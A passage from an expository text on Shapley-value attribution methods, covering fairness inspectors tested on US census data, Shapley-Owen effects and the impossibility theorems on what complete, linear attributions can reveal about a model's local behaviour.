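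In the ten records, suppose again that $x_2$ is race and the model returns the neighbourhood, $x_1$. The interventional value of $x_1$ is 0.5 or −0.5, and an inspector that uses only this number has an AUC of 0.8. The inspector applies a data-centric test to model-centric values, and it detects redlining even though race is not an input.

A protected input's own Shapley value can be zero even when the model's predictions depend statistically on that input. Mougan and colleagues give an example where $x_1$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is $x_2=x_1^2$, and the model is a multiple of $x_1$. The interventional value of $x_2$ is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional value is also zero because $x_1$ averages zero at either value of $x_2$. But one group's predictions are twice as spread out as the other's, so the predictions depend on $x_2$.

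In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compares the inspector with a similar test that uses only the predictions. The comparison uses US census data, with racial categories as the groups.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from Shapley values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
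| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last two rows, a test for demographic parity would find almost nothing, while the inspector can tell the groups apart.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that an inspector that beats chance proves the model treats groups differently. This claim is too strong if it means that the model applies different rules to them. A model that uses one formula to score everyone by education alone would fail the test if the groups differ in education. The inspector shows that the groups' predictions come from different inputs, and the auditor still has to judge whether those inputs are legitimate.

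### The census comparison

Mougan and colleagues also checked whether the inspector's results depend on the kind of Shapley value. They used a linear model and a linear inspector for four census tasks and compared the groups White and Other.

| Task | AUC, interventional | AUC, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| Same address | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
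| Commute | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

The differences are about one part in a million. Mougan Navarro concludes that the two kinds of value can differ for a single person, but that the differences largely vanish when an analyst compares whole distributions.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. For a linear model, both kinds of value are linear functions of the same inputs. A linear inspector can usually offset the difference between them with different coefficients and sort people the same way. The AUCs would therefore match even if the values were very different.

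In that case the inspector's coefficients should differ, but those for the income task are almost identical. The coefficient for marital status, for example, is 0.348170 with interventional values and 0.348190 with conditional ones. The two coefficients for working hours have opposite signs, but this is probably a misprint, because the listed difference between them is tiny. Marital status, age and family relationship are strongly related in any census, so conditional values should have moved credit between them. Most likely, the software returned nearly the same values in both modes. A better test would use a non-linear model and first confirm that the two sets of values differ. Until someone runs such a test, the reversal that Aas and colleagues found for a mortgage customer is a better guide to how much the choice between interventional and conditional values can matter.

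### Limits on the importance of sensitive inputs

Another approach to fairness, proposed in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, limits how much of the output's variance may come from sensitive inputs. The paper argues that limits on single inputs are not enough, citing Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of a lawsuit by Black women. The court dismissed the case because the employer had hired women, although all of them were white. An analysis of sex alone would miss such discrimination, so the measure should also cover combinations of inputs.

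Shapley-Owen effects extend Shapley effects to sets of inputs. For a pair $i$ and $j$, the effect is

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the variance that $S$ explains. The bracket measures how much more the two inputs add together than they add separately.

The paper's example has three independent fair coins and a decision that equals $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. The variance of the decision is 1/4. The Shapley effects are 1/16 for $x_1$ and 3/32 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/32 for $x_1$, but then the three effects would not add up to 1/4.) The pair effects are 1/16 for $x_1$ with $x_2$, 1/16 for $x_1$ with $x_3$, and 0 for $x_2$ with $x_3$.

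The paper wrongly infers from this zero that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect on the outcome as a set, and that the decision is "completely unbiased" with respect to them. Together they explain 1/8, which is half of the variance. The zero means only that they explain no more together than the sum of what each explains alone. An auditor who wants to limit the influence of race and sex as a set should use $v$ for the set, or its total index, and use the pair effect only to see whether the two interact.

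Dependence between inputs makes pair effects even harder to interpret. The pair effect of −0.36 found earlier for $f(x)=x_1$ in the ten records reflects duplicated information, not an interaction. A real interaction and a duplication could also cancel, in which case the auditor would see a pair effect of zero.

None of these effects shows which group benefits. Race could account for the same share of variance in two models that favour opposite groups, so an auditor also needs each group's average prediction.

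### Comparing the model with the data

When outcomes are known, an analyst can use influence measures to check the model. Iooss, Chabridon and Pelamatti (2023), in *Global Importance Measures for Machine Learning Model Interpretability, an Overview*, suggest comparing each input's importance to the model's predictions with its importance to the observed outcomes. If an input explains much of the outcome but little of the prediction, the model may have missed a relationship. The COMPAS study found such a gap for gender.

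Scholbeck and colleagues warn that importance scores from different methods often can't be compared. The analyst should therefore compute the same measure twice from the same records, once with the outcomes and once with the predictions. The two results can differ if, for example, the true outcome is $x_1$ but the model returns $x_2$. Comparing measures that do and don't account for the dependence between inputs then shows whether inputs are redundant.

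| Records and measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, closed index for the outcome | 1 | 0.36 |
| All ten, closed index for the prediction | 0.36 | 1 |
| Eight matched, closed index for the outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Eight matched, closed index for the prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Eight matched, index for the prediction with inputs drawn independently | 0 | 1 |

With all ten records, the first two rows disagree because the model is wrong about the two mismatched cases. In the eight matched records, the model is always right and the closed indices agree. Only the last row differs, because it shows which of two identical inputs the program reads. An analyst who compared the last row directly with the outcome would see a large disagreement and might look for a nonexistent error.

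The check has two weaknesses. Noise in the outcome lowers every index computed from it, even if the model is as good as possible, so the analyst should compare the relative sizes of the inputs' indices. Agreement also doesn't prove that the model is right. The model $f(x)=1-x_1$ has the same indices as the outcome $x_1$, but it is wrong every time. The check can help locate a fault, but the analyst still has to measure the prediction error.

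### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Many people who ask for an explanation want to know how a small change in their own details would have affected the result, such as whether a slightly higher income would have raised their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't answer such questions reliably.

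- Complete: the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction over a baseline population.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP, as usually computed, and integrated gradients are complete and linear in this sense. Conditional Shapley values are complete but not linear, since they give $x_1$ only 0.35 in the ten records when $f(x)=x_1$. The problem still applies to them, because they equal the interventional values whenever the baseline inputs are independent.

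A simple case with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and someone with $x=0$ wants to know whether $f$ rises or falls between −0.2 and 0.2. Consider the two models

$$f(x)=\pm x+c\,\max(|x|-0.2,\ 0).$$

Near the person, one model's output rises and the other's falls, whatever $c$ is. By completeness, the attribution is $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$, which is $-0.32c$ for both models. With $c=-3.125$, both get an attribution of 1, and changing $c$ can give both any other attribution. The attribution reflects how the model behaves far from the person, so the person can't learn the slope nearby from it. Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs, because a function that depends on only one of them must get the same attribution as it would if that were the only input.

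The theorem implies that if a user has only the attribution to go on, their worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and their worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, the same total they would get by tossing a coin.

Two assumptions are necessary. The first is that the input varies continuously near the case (or takes more than a few values) and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that have any local behaviour the user is considering and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption but linear models do not, which is why interventional values did so well in the loan test.

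The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the methods usually work. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for simple models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with random $a$ and for suitable baselines, the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and compared the attributions with the model's actual response when they varied one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the response and whether there was much response at all. Simpler local methods, including the gradient and LIME, could do better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

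Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this inference needs further assumptions. The word "fails" is a small example of the same error, although the theorem doesn't cover inputs with only two values.

### Asking the model directly

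Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model as often as the task requires. An analyst can test whether an applicant should raise or lower an input by varying it over the range the applicant could achieve and recording the predictions. The analyst can test whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis by changing the watermark's pixels and checking the output. In their experiments, 20 runs per input were enough to define the correct answer. The gradient is sufficient for infinitely small changes.

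This approach needs access to the model, and the number of runs grows quickly if several inputs change at once. It holds the other inputs fixed, so it may again evaluate cases that never occur. Hancox-Li and Kumar's objection still applies, since an applicant who takes a second job changes more than their income. But the analyst can choose realistic combinations to test, whereas a single attribution averages over combinations chosen in advance.

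These experiments all concern faithfulness to $f$ and do not test whether people benefit from attributions. The theorem limits that benefit, because if no rule can recover the local behaviour from an attribution alone, neither can a person. Someone who also knows the subject or can see the records might do better.

Neither Fel and colleagues nor Mougan and colleagues tested their methods with users, and the clarity ratings in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* do not measure whether an explanation helped anyone. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive attributions, the results of direct queries or no explanation, then give them a task with a known answer. Loan applicants would succeed if they named a change they could make that would get them approved by the bank's model.
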